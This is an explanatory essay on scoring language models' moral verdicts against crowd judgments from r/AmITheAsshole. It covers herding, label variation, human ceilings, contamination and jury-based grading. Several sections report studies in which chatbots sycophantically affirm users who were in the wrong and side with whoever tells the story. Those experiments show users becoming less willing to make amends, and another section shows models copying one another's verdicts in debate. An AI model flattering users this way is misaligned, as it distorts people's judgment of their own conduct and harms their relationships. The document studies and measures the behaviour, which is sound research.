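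The advice questions don't depend on verdict labels, but upvotes still influenced which human answers were used. Professional columnists answered only 39 of the 3,027 questions. The other human answers came from Reddit, and nearly all were the highest-voted or best-rated replies. If Reddit users favor blunt answers, or if an early blunt answer takes the lead in votes and keeps it, the human affirmation rate of 39% understates how often ordinary people would affirm the same person. But the bias would have to be very large to explain the 48-point gap between the human answers and the AI models.

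GPT-4o picked the harmful statements out of posts on another advice forum, so they don't depend on verdicts or upvotes. Two research assistants checked 388 of them. One judged that 85% described actions it would be harmful to affirm, and the other judged that 97% did. In the same worst case as before, the endorsement rate on the truly harmful statements would be at least 38% if the first assistant was right, or 45% if the second was. However, the statements are single sentences without their context, so it is often unclear what a model is endorsing.

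### Which humans to compare a chatbot with

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments show a causal effect on users but raises questions about the method, including the choice of human baseline. In a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not capture how people deal with one another in real life, where humans are likely to be sycophantic too. Meng also warns that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

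In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), the researchers concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users see AI as neutral and objective. Friends and relatives might judge differently, and the researchers leave open whether that would widen or narrow the gap.

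Meng's objection is stronger for the advice questions, where a friend's encouragement may be just what the person needs, than for the YTA posts. Somebody who asks "am I the asshole?" is asking for a judgment, and a friend who says no out of loyalty hasn't shown that the answer is no. Neither letter addresses the possibility that the neutral outsiders were mistaken.

### Telling the same quarrel from each side

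A model that sides with a poster whom Reddit users blamed may be flattering the poster or applying different moral standards from those users. *ELEPHANT* includes a test meant to distinguish between the two. The benchmark bases its idea of sycophancy on sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A model can protect a user's face by affirming it or by avoiding anything that would challenge it.

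Cheng and colleagues measure four kinds of sycophancy on this basis:

- Validation means telling users that their feelings or views are understandable or right.
- Indirectness means hedging instead of giving clear guidance.
- Framing means accepting a questionable assumption in the user's account.
- Moral sycophancy means siding with the user whichever side of a conflict the user is on.

For the first three, the score is the model's rate minus the rate in the human answers. On the YTA posts, the average model validated the poster 50 percentage points more often than the top comments did, was indirect 57 points more often and accepted the poster's framing 34 points more often. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, validated posters about as often as the top comments did and accepted their framing 21 points less often.

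These scores partly measure politeness. GPT-4o told one poster, who wanted payment for emotional labour, that it was understandable to feel upset, and the reply appears as an example of validation. A model could write that sentence and then explain why the poster was wrong. The human comments used for comparison are also unusually harsh, because they are the top-voted comments on posts where the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong.

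The test for moral sycophancy starts from posts with an NTA label. GPT-4o selected the posts in which the other person was clearly in the wrong and rewrote each story from that person's point of view, which produced 1,591 pairs of stories. Each model judged both stories in a pair, again answering only YTA or NTA. Its score is the share of pairs in which it answered NTA to both stories.

Such a pair can expose an inconsistency without anyone knowing which person was right:

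| Who was at fault | Right answer to the original | Right answer to the rewritten story | NTA to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other person | NTA | YTA | One mistake |
| Only the poster | YTA | NTA | One mistake |
| Both | YTA | YTA | Two mistakes |
| Neither | NTA | NTA | No mistake |

If the crowd cleared the wrong person, the case moves from the first row to the second, but a model that clears both people is still mistaken. This holds even if herding and voter selection reversed the verdict on every post in the set. Only cases in the last row are a problem for the measurement.

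On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of pairs, but the rate varied widely. It was 15% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o, and between 49% and 68% for the seven models with downloadable weights. Flipping a coin for each story would clear both people in 25% of pairs, so those seven clearly favoured whoever was telling the story, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 did better than chance.

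The low scores may even come entirely from pairs in which nobody was at fault. If such pairs made up 15% of the set and a model correctly cleared both people in all of them, it would score 15% without making a mistake. The average of 48% is much harder to explain this way, because with 15% of such pairs, the models would still have cleared both people in at least 39% of the rest.

GPT-4o was supposed to remove these pairs, but it was an odd choice because it had to decide from the poster's account whether the other person was clearly in the wrong, and the benchmark's own results show that it tends to side with the poster. It may therefore have kept some quarrels in which neither person did anything wrong.

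The rewriting could create more of them. In one original post, an aunt asks whether she was wrong not to give her niece money for graduation. In the rewritten version, the niece asks whether she is wrong to feel disappointed after spending three weeks at her aunt's house. One can consistently clear them both because the questions are different. The aunt didn't owe her niece money, and the niece can't help being disappointed.

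GPT-4o was instructed to replace "am I the asshole?" in the rewritten stories with a question about whether the other person was the asshole "for doing this to me". If a story ended that way, NTA would clear the original poster again, so answering NTA to both versions would be consistent. Seven of the nine rewritten stories printed in the appendix instead ask whether the narrator was wrong, and the other two are excerpts that contain no question. GPT-4o probably didn't follow the instruction literally, but anyone who reuses the 1,591 pairs should check which question the rewritten stories ask.

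A further experiment casts some doubt on flattery as the explanation. The researchers rewrote the stories in the third person, so that they no longer seemed to be about the user. If the models were mainly flattering the user, they should then have cleared both people much less often. But the rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for a small Llama model, and it rose from 67% to 68% for a larger one. These models may side with whoever's point of view a story follows, or they may rarely call anyone an asshole. The result is much the same for a user who was in the wrong, but a developer would need a different remedy for each cause.

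The researchers finished these tests in September 2025, and the newest model they included was GPT-5. On the YTA posts, GPT-5 validated posters less than GPT-4o did (45 points above the top comments, compared with 76) and was far less indirect (25 points versus 87), but it accepted their framing slightly more often (41 points versus 34). Progress on one kind of sycophancy therefore doesn't guarantee progress on another, and neither the 51% nor the 48% should be taken as a rate for the models people use at the end of 2026.

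### What affirmation does to people

Cheng and colleagues also tested how affirmation affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four situations adapted from forum posts where the top comment had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had cleared the poster. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

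In the first experiment, participants who read the affirming reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to make amends was 28% lower. The second experiment gave similar results, and believing that a person rather than an AI had written the reply made no difference to these judgments.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends.

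Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, these differences are good evidence that the chatbot's stance changes what people think of their own behaviour. That conclusion doesn't depend on a verdict about who was at fault, but the claim that affirmation distorted people's judgment requires that they were in the wrong. The evidence for that in the first two experiments is four top comments. The third experiment has no such evidence, because nobody judged who was at fault and the researchers deliberately chose kinds of conflict in which either side could have a reasonable case.

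Some of the participants in the third experiment had presumably done nothing wrong. For them, the critical chatbot was the misleading one, and an apology it prompted may have been unnecessary. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the one-point difference could come from affirmation raising people's opinion of themselves, from criticism lowering it, or from both. The researchers explain that they left out neutral replies because participants often took them as approval. That is a fair reason, but the experiment still can't separate the two effects.

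The affirming chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical one. This suggests harm no matter who was at fault, because even someone who was entirely in the right may need to understand why the other person is upset. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference, since similar shares described the affirming chatbot (7%) and the critical one (8%) as objective or unbiased.

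Across the experiments, participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third they were 13% more likely to say they would use the same AI again. Data used to train chatbots shows a weaker form of the same preference. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice, and found that 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, against 33% of the rejected ones. In Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, the larger gap was in indirectness, which appeared in 47% of preferred replies and 41% of rejected ones. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favour affirmation even if people had judged every reply in private, without seeing earlier votes.

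## Grading against the spread of verdicts instead of the winner

A verdict label records only which side won, so sycophancy scores based on such labels treat a nearly even split the same as a unanimous verdict. Researchers can instead compare a model's answers with the share of commenters who gave each verdict. This uses more of the information in a thread, but it also makes the score sensitive to distortions that change the shares without changing the winner.

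### Keeping the disagreement or throwing it out

Lourie and colleagues built an early dataset that kept the disagreement among voters. They collected 626,714 verdicts on posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and trained models to predict how the verdicts on each post divided among the five codes. A model trained this way can learn which quarrels divide people as well as who usually wins them.

The median post in their data has only eight verdicts, too few to measure the split precisely. If 70% of all readers would clear a poster, the share among eight randomly chosen readers will differ from 70% by about 13 percentage points on average. Even a model that predicted the true split exactly would therefore appear to be off by about 13 points on such a post.

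Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) excluded contested cases from ETHICS, the benchmark they introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. ETHICS has more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. About 11,000 of the commonsense examples are long posts from r/AmITheAsshole. To get cases with uncontroversial answers, the researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them agreed on whether the poster was in the wrong.

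The researchers added up the upvotes for each verdict. A post could therefore qualify with only two comments, one with 96 upvotes clearing the poster and one with 4 blaming them. That isn't the same as 96 out of 100 people reaching the same verdict independently, because early votes could have produced part of the apparent consensus. Still, a 95% threshold probably removes most posts whose winner depended on luck, since a verdict that many readers reject would usually attract a rival comment with some upvotes.

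The threshold also removes most of the posts that are hard to judge. The benchmark has no posts with a majority between 60% and 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only about 1,000 divided posts, which split between 40% and 60%, as a separate test of whether models could recognise controversy. The models of the time did poorly. Given one divided post and one clear post, they were less sure about the divided one between 56% and 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

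ETHICS also has a "hard" test set, and there is more reason to doubt its labels. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small models and picked the examples the models did worst on. A mislabelled post can look hard because a model that judges it sensibly is marked wrong. The researchers rechecked agreement on the normal test set's examples but describe no such recheck for the hard one. RoBERTa-large scored 90.4% on the normal commonsense test and 63.4% on the hard one, and wrong labels may account for some of the drop. Researchers still test models on ETHICS, as in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

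### The human ceiling

When people disagree, no model can agree with all of them. Suppose 70% of commenters clear a poster and 30% blame them. Even a model that predicts this split exactly does best by always answering "not the asshole", which matches a randomly drawn commenter 70% of the time, the human ceiling for this post. The ceiling for a whole test is the average consensus level of its posts, which is 66% for the mostly divided dilemmas in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

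People score below this ceiling. Two commenters drawn at random from the 70–30 post agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that beats the average person at matching other people may therefore just be better at guessing the popular answer, without having better moral judgment.

The ceiling is higher when the correct answer is the majority verdict, but it isn't 100% if the majority comes from a small sample. With eight commenters and a true split of 70 to 30, the minority view wins about 6% of the time and the vote is tied about 14% of the time. If a coin flip settles the ties, a model that always predicts the true majority view would match the label on 87% of such posts.

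Lourie and colleagues estimated the ceiling without knowing the true splits. They estimated how splits vary across the whole dataset, then combined this general pattern with each post's own verdict counts to get a range of plausible true splits for that post. They drew a split from that range and scored it as though it were a model's prediction. They repeated this thousands of times and averaged the scores.

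On the five-verdict test, the estimated ceiling was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each verdict equal weight. People scored 0.49 and the best models about 0.30. In a simpler task, crowdworkers compared two short descriptions of actions and picked the less ethical one. The ceiling there was 0.85, people scored 0.80 and the best model scored 0.78. So the models of the time had more trouble with long stories than with basic moral comparisons.

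The method assumes that people judged independently, which is reasonable for the crowdworkers but not for the forum. Lourie and colleagues point out that the reply box appears above the comments, so people can answer before reading what others wrote, but they don't have to.

Herding can make the estimated ceiling too high. Suppose readers of a certain kind of post would split 60 to 40 in private, but early comments push half of these threads to 75% and the other half to 45%. If nothing in the posts indicates which way a thread went, the best prediction from the text is 60%, which misses by 15 points every time. The method would assume that an ideal model could predict the 75% and the 45%, so part of the gap between a model's score and the ceiling would be due to luck that no model could predict.

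### How far a prediction is from the crowd

To grade a predicted split, a researcher needs a measure of distance. Lourie and colleagues recommend two. The first is total variation distance, which for a two-way verdict is simply the difference between the two percentages. The second is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to verdicts that people actually gave. If a share *p* of the crowd clears the poster and the model predicts *q*, the cross-entropy is

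−*p* × ln *q* − (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*).

Lower is better on both measures. The table compares them for a post on which 70% of commenters cleared the poster.

| Model's predicted share for "not the asshole" | Graded against the winner | Total variation distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Right | 0 points | 0.61 |
| 50% | Tie | 20 points | 0.69 |
| 30% | Wrong | 40 points | 0.95 |
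| 99% | Right | 29 points | 1.39 |
| 100% | Right | 30 points | Infinite |

Grading against the winner gives full marks to models that put 70%, 99% or 100% on the most popular verdict. Total variation distance ranks the 100% model only slightly ahead of one that puts 30% on that verdict and so picks the wrong side. Cross-entropy ranks the 100% model last, because it assigns zero probability to a verdict that three in ten commenters gave. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the order of two models. That choice depends on whether one thinks it worse to favor the less popular verdict or to give it no probability.

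For Lourie and colleagues' five-verdict task, the best model had a cross-entropy of 1.03, and the estimated performance ceiling was 0.74. Assigning each verdict equal probability would score 1.61. A fairer baseline is to predict the forum's overall verdict frequencies for every post, regardless of the story, which would score roughly 1.13. Using the story closed about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling.

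A model may also predict 50% either because it is confident that people are evenly split or because it is uncertain how they split. Lourie and colleagues changed the last step of their models to give a range of possible splits instead of a single one. A narrow range around 50% then signals real controversy, while a wide range signals that the model is uncertain.

### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent comparison of this kind. The team collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 comments, but analysed only 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 each. They kept the verdicts YTA ("you're the asshole") and NTA ("not the asshole"), relabelling them "unacceptable" and "acceptable". Each model then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The gap is the difference between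 the share of human judgments and the share of model judgments that were "acceptable".

The three OpenAI models tested had average gaps of 23 to 25 points, and the worst model, Databricks' DBRX, had a gap of 34. A panel that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model had the smallest gap, at 22 points. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't help.

Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgment only when people largely agree. The models' verdicts were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but in the most divided dilemmas the gap grew to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the OpenAI models.

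That description is fair, but much of the pattern follows from the measure. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a small gap on near-unanimous posts and a large one on divided posts. Such a model's score is easy to work out because the dilemmas are spread almost equally over five levels of consensus. The table also includes a model that ignores the story and answers "acceptable" exactly half the time.

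| Consensus level | Always gives the majority verdict | Always splits its answers 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 45 points | 5 points |
| 0.6–0.7 | 35 points | 15 points |
| 0.7–0.8 | 25 points | 25 points |
| 0.8–0.9 | 15 points | 35 points |
| 0.9–1.0 | 5 points | 45 points |
| Average | 25 points | 25 points |

Both would average 25 points, about the same as the OpenAI models. One has the majority verdict for every post and the other has no information, so the average gap is a poor measure of a model's understanding. The breakdown by consensus level is more useful, and it shows that the real models behaved more like the first. Russo and colleagues observed that on divided dilemmas the models often settled on one answer, usually "acceptable".

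The researchers also compared people's and models' reasons. Ten values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up only 35% of theirs. The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, builds on this difference. For each answer, it randomly draws a few values that people tend to mention when discussing the dilemma's topic and instructs the model to judge with those values in mind. The model's answers then vary with the draw, much as verdicts vary between commenters.

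With this method, the average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. The 5-point gap is surprisingly small. If a model's true rate is exactly 50% and it answers 32 times, the observed share will miss 50% by 7 points on average through chance alone. Reducing that to 5 points would take about twice as many answers per dilemma, even if the model had no other source of error. The most divided dilemmas may have had more judgments than the rest, or the researchers may have averaged over dilemmas before taking the difference, which would let errors in opposite directions cancel. They also took the values from the comments on the same dilemmas they used for testing, so it is unclear how well the method would work on new ones.

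Some of the improvement may come from random variety, since anything that makes a model's answers vary will help on a 50–50 post. But random variety can't explain all of it, because the gap did not shrink when the researchers drew from six broad moral foundations instead of their 60 specific values.

Russo and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on this measure is also less useful to a person asking for advice. Most people ask only once, so if a model says "acceptable" in 70% of its runs, three users in ten will hear the opposite verdict, and none will learn that opinion is divided. A single answer that explained the disagreement would serve them better, but it would earn no credit on this test.

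### How models differ from Redditors and from one another

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models, now old, 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023 and asked for one of the forum's five verdicts on each. The models used these verdicts in very different proportions. Redditors' top comments gave NTA on 76% of the posts. Anthropic's Claude Haiku gave it on 87%, and Meta's small Llama 2, which blamed nearly every poster, gave it on 1%. Mistral's small model mostly chose the verdicts that blame everybody or nobody.

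The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for systematic disagreement. A model that always answered NTA would match most of the forum's verdicts, because most are NTA, but its alpha would be about −0.1. GPT-4 had the highest agreement with Redditors, at 0.34, and agreed no more with the other large models, at 0.27 to 0.32. When GPT-4 judged the same posts again, its alpha with its first verdicts was 0.85, so most of its differences from the other models were not random.

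One post shows what lies behind such numbers. An 18-year-old with social anxiety asked her sibling to go into a shop and buy her an emergency contraceptive pill. The sibling refused and told her to do it herself. Two of the models blamed the sibling, two cleared the sibling, two blamed nobody and one blamed both. Most of them treated the case as a question of whether to help someone face her fears. The top commenter, who blamed the sibling, argued that an unwanted pregnancy was too much to risk for a lesson in confidence. Neither a label nor a percentage would reveal that most of the models had missed the point of the story. (The researchers picked this post because the models disagreed so much, so it isn't typical.)

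Taken together, the seven models' verdicts did reflect how divided people were. The more models returned NTA, the larger the share of commenters who had chosen it, and the same was true of YTA. This is an average over thousands of posts, so it doesn't make a vote among models a reliable estimate for any one post. But it does suggest that disagreement among models is a useful warning that people may have disagreed more than the label shows.

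### Herding distorts percentages more easily than winners

These percentages come from comment tallies, so one heavily upvoted comment no longer decides the answer, but herding can still affect them, and it can change the spread without changing the winning label. Suppose readers would split 55 to 45 in favour of a poster, but the first comments lead others to follow and the thread ends at 70 to 30. The label is still NTA, so a test based on the winner is unaffected. A test based on the spread would mark a model as 15 points off for predicting the split that readers would have produced in private, and would give a perfect score to a model that had learned to exaggerate majorities the way threads do.

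The same applies to voter selection. A shift of a point or two from the forum's gender imbalance rarely changes the winner, but it changes the percentages on many posts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the outside panel supported the forum's majority about 7 points less than commenters did. A model that predicted the panel perfectly would therefore be off by at least that much on average when graded against the forum. Differences of that size between two models are hard to interpret unless the test uses privately collected judgments.

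### Whether a departure from the crowd is a judgment

A model that disagrees with the crowd may have a considered view, or it may have answered differently this time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by the two researchers who ran the seven-model comparison, helps distinguish these cases. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 posts in 11 ways meant to leave the conflict unchanged, and asked four other models to judge each version. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the conflict.

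Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than expected from asking again, since the models changed their verdicts on 4% to 13% of unedited posts. Adding remarks meant to win or lose sympathy changed 10.8% of verdicts. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or in the first person without the forum's language, changed 24.3%.

Attempts to win sympathy sometimes backfired. One man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the post was rewritten to end with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was the asshole, three models switched to blaming him. A human reader might also like him less after that sentence, even though his behavior was the same in both versions.

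Verdicts that blamed everybody or nobody were the least stable, and verdicts that blamed only the other person were the most stable. The percentages given for each verdict are too high to fit the overall rate of 12.4%, so the order is more reliable than the numbers. Models were also more likely to change a verdict if they had been inconsistent about the original post. A model's departures from the crowd therefore need the most checking when the post is ambiguous.

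The verdicts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. On unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, the part of the input where developers usually set a model's behaviour, changed 22.5%. Giving the models the post without instructions changed 55%. Across the whole sample, the models blamed only the poster in 38% of cases when asked for a verdict first, but in 9% when they could reply freely.

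These comparisons probably overstate how much the instructions matter on ordinary posts. The researchers chose a sample with equal numbers of each main verdict, so unstable verdicts are far more common in it than on the forum. Another model also sorted the free replies into verdicts, and even two human raters agreed on only 66% of the replies they checked. They agreed on 89% when they only had to say whether a reply blamed the poster, so the drop in blame is better established than the 55% figure.

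Models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same sample. Their reasoning contained more double-checking on posts with unstable verdicts, which suggests that they detected the difficulty but did not resolve it.

Instability of this size can account for many apparent disagreements with the crowd. Suppose a model's settled view differs from the label on 15 posts in 100, and each run has a 15% chance of giving the opposite verdict. The model will disagree with the label on about 26 posts, and on half of those its settled view will actually match the label. If the researcher asks twice and counts only disagreements that occur both times, about 15% will be accidental in this way. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because the same ambiguous posts tend to produce unstable answers every time. Repeating the question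 in the same words also can't reveal whether the verdict depends on the wording.

The researchers did not show the rewritten stories to people, who might also judge a story differently when "I" becomes "the main person". A changed verdict is therefore not always a mistake. But if a model blames someone in one version and clears them in another, neither verdict is good evidence that the crowd was wrong.

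### Models that follow one another

When several models discuss a case to try to reach a more reliable verdict, the result can depend on which one speaks first, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 posts for up to four rounds, choosing the posts with the most divided comments out of 3,272 from early 2025.

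In one version, the models answered at the same time and saw each other's answers only afterwards. GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in at most 3.1% of these debates. In the other version, the models took turns. They agreed within the first round in nearly 90% of debates when Claude went first and GPT-4.1 second, but in only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first.

The researchers measured this effect by estimating how much the odds of a verdict rose when another model had just given it in the same round. The odds were multiplied by 9.20 for GPT-4.1, by 5.21 for Gemini and by 1.03 for Claude. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise give a verdict 30% of the time, it would give it about 80% of the time after one other model had done so. For Claude, the same 30% would rise to about 31%. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested separately, was less likely to give a verdict it had just seen.

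This is herding, as on the forum, so unanimity after a debate is weak evidence that the verdict is right. When all three models debated, they agreed in nearly every case, but their verdict could depend on the order in which they spoke. A researcher who wants several opinions should collect them separately before any discussion, for the same reason that a forum would need private votes.

Even the prospect of a debate changed some answers. When Gemini judged posts alone, it cleared the poster and blamed the other person in about 27% of cases. In the first round of a simultaneous debate, before seeing any other answer, it did so in about 51%. The researchers ran each debate only once and note that newer models may behave differently. The result still makes it hard to say which set of Gemini's verdicts a grader should compare with the crowd's.

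### Posts that a model may already have read

A model can answer consistently from memory, so stability isn't proof of judgment either. Developers train models on large amounts of text from Reddit, and an archived thread contains both the story and the verdicts. If a model has memorized the verdicts on 20% of a test's posts and would get 70% of the others right, it will score 76%. The extra 6 points don't measure how it would judge a new quarrel. Memory can also improve its match with the spread of verdicts if its training data included many of the comments.

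The older datasets are the most exposed to this problem because their posts have been online for years. Recent studies therefore use posts written after the models' training data ends. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose their period for this reason, though not every developer disclosed its cutoff dates, and the studies of rewording and debate likewise used posts from early 2025. Newer models may be trained on those posts, so a set that was safe for GPT-4.1 may not be safe for a model released in late 2026.

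As a further precaution, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each recent post without the forum's usual language, then asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from r/AmITheAsshole. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never attributed to the forum. This tests whether a post sounds like the forum, not whether a model was trained on it. The filter may also have left an unusual set of quarrels.

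The commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged the retellings. Since a change in point of view can alter nearly a quarter of a model's verdicts, some of the gap between people and models may come from differences in the text they read.

Testing on new posts also can't remove what a model has learned about the forum in general. A model trained on many thousands of old threads may have learned that commenters usually clear the poster and are strict about personal boundaries. It can apply those patterns to a quarrel nobody has posted before, and agree with the crowd even where the crowd's habits lead to the wrong verdict.

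## How to grade a model that disagrees with the crowd and may be right

A model that keeps giving a verdict the crowd rejects may be wrong, or its disagreement may be justified, meaning that careful, independent judges would uphold it on the merits. An agreement score counts both cases as errors. If the forum misjudges 10 posts in 100, a model that judges all 100 correctly scores 90%, while a model that always matches the forum scores 100%. Training the first model to raise its score would teach it the forum's mistakes.

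Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare predicting people's moral judgments to predicting their answers in mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted those answers would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The paper cites studies based on r/AmITheAsshole as examples of testing prediction when the aim is to test reasoning. The comparison works only if moral questions have answers that people can get wrong, which some philosophers deny.

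### Three standards for a correct answer

A "correct" answer can mean the one the forum's members would give, or the one a defined public, such as the adults of one country, would give after reading the post alone and thinking it over. It can also mean the answer that the reasons best support.

An invented case shows how these standards can give three different answers. A 23-year-old had promised to help at home until her father recovered from surgery. After three weeks she left for a job in another city, and her parents are furious. On the forum, 70% of commenters write NTA ("not the asshole"), because adult children don't owe their parents a career. In a private survey of adults in her country, 60% blame her for breaking a promise. Nothing in the post shows whether she talked to her parents before she took the job. Careful judges might decide that the verdict depends on this and that the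 best answer is to ask.

| Model's answer | What the forum would say | What the public would say | What the reasons support |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA ("not the asshole") | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| YTA ("you're the asshole") | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| INFO ("not enough info") | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Each standard has its uses. A company predicting the forum's reaction needs the forum's verdicts, while someone asking for advice usually wants the answer with the best reasons.

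For some posts, more than one answer may be right. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as measurement and separate several reasons why labels vary, including the difficulty of the item, the labeller's bias and passing circumstances. Their framework can assume one truth for everybody or a different truth for each person, and it includes a test of which assumption fits a task better. The test is useful before choosing an answer key, but it can't prove that a moral question has a single right answer, since people may also agree because they share a mistake.

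### Leaving out the posts that divide people

The simplest remedy is to grade only on posts where nearly everyone agreed, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their 95% threshold. Such labels depend less on chance early votes and on who happened to comment.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating all disagreement as noise. Plank uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between people who label the same item, which arise because the item is ambiguous, people really disagree or several answers are valid. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Taking the majority label or dropping low-agreement items removes both plausible variation and errors. In research Plank cites on whether one sentence follows from another, at least 20% of the items showed plausible variation, and the share is probably higher for quarrels between relatives.

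Dropping divided posts also hides the cases where models match people worst. Russo and colleagues found that the match gets worse as people disagree more. They suggest that these are also the cases where people most need advice, because hardly anyone has to ask about an obvious wrong. And the filter doesn't remove posts that nearly everyone misjudges.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a more careful filter. Annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation. In one example, a label failed this test even though the annotator's colleagues had found the explanation reasonable. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or 5 minutes per item. *EVADE* (2025) explores whether language models could write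 and check the explanations instead.

A researcher could do the same with moral verdicts. This would identify a reader who misunderstood which sister had paid for the wedding, but not one who understood the story and judged it by a bad principle.

### Choosing the jury

A researcher can also decide openly whose judgment should count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system for this and tested it on online comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The user then chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men of various ethnic backgrounds. The system picks annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same makeup and reports the median result.

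Its predictions missed individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody. A version that used only the annotators' group memberships missed by 0.81. Much of the improvement came from information about individuals, which is a reason not to treat "what women think" as a single opinion.

Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to choose juries and analysed 16 of them. On average, these juries reversed about 14% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time on the reversed comments and 37% of the time on the others. But the jury system predicts ratings more accurately than the standard model for the same annotators, so some reversals may come from its greater accuracy rather than the choice of jurors.

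The best argument for naming a jury is that every label already reflects somebody's judgment, and people can challenge a choice they can see. The main objection is that whoever picks the jury can determine the verdict. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could choose racist jurors, and that a company could blame the jury for decisions that are the company's responsibility. Choosing a jury is difficult even for someone honest. Several moderators gave more seats to groups with relevant experience, but both mothers and daughters have relevant experience of a quarrel between a mother and her adult daughter.

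It helps to publish the jury's composition, as Gordon and colleagues recommend. Their system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its decision. If replacing one of twelve jurors would reverse it, a grader should probably treat the case as undecided.

This system would be hard to apply to r/AmITheAsshole, where most commenters don't state their age or gender and the voters are anonymous. It would also learn each person's verdicts from threads where people could see one another's comments. A researcher would need new verdicts from people who judged in private and said who they were.

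### Asking new judges who can't see the votes

Having a fresh panel read only the post removes herding and the early-vote effect. The panel also shouldn't see how confident other people were. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, some participants saw only how certain the forum's commenters on each side had sounded, and 10.6% of their judgments weakened, twice the rate in the control group. Participants tended to become firmer when commenters on their own side sounded certain. The researchers point out that this could help a minority resist pressure, but could also keep people from correcting a mistake.

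A panel that judges privately still hears only the poster's account, and its members may share the forum's blind spots. A small panel can also get the public's majority view wrong by chance. As in the earlier Condorcet example, a majority of nine people drawn from a public split 60 to 40 will side with the minority about 27% of the time. Getting that below 5% takes about 65 people. For a post on which 80% of the public would agree, a panel of nine gets the majority wrong only about 2% of the time, so a grader can use small panels for clear cases and save money for the divided ones.

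### Grading the reasons

If the aim is to find the best-reasoned answer, it makes sense to read the reasons. A grader can then credit a model that noticed a fact most commenters missed, and withhold credit from one that reached the right verdict by a bad argument.

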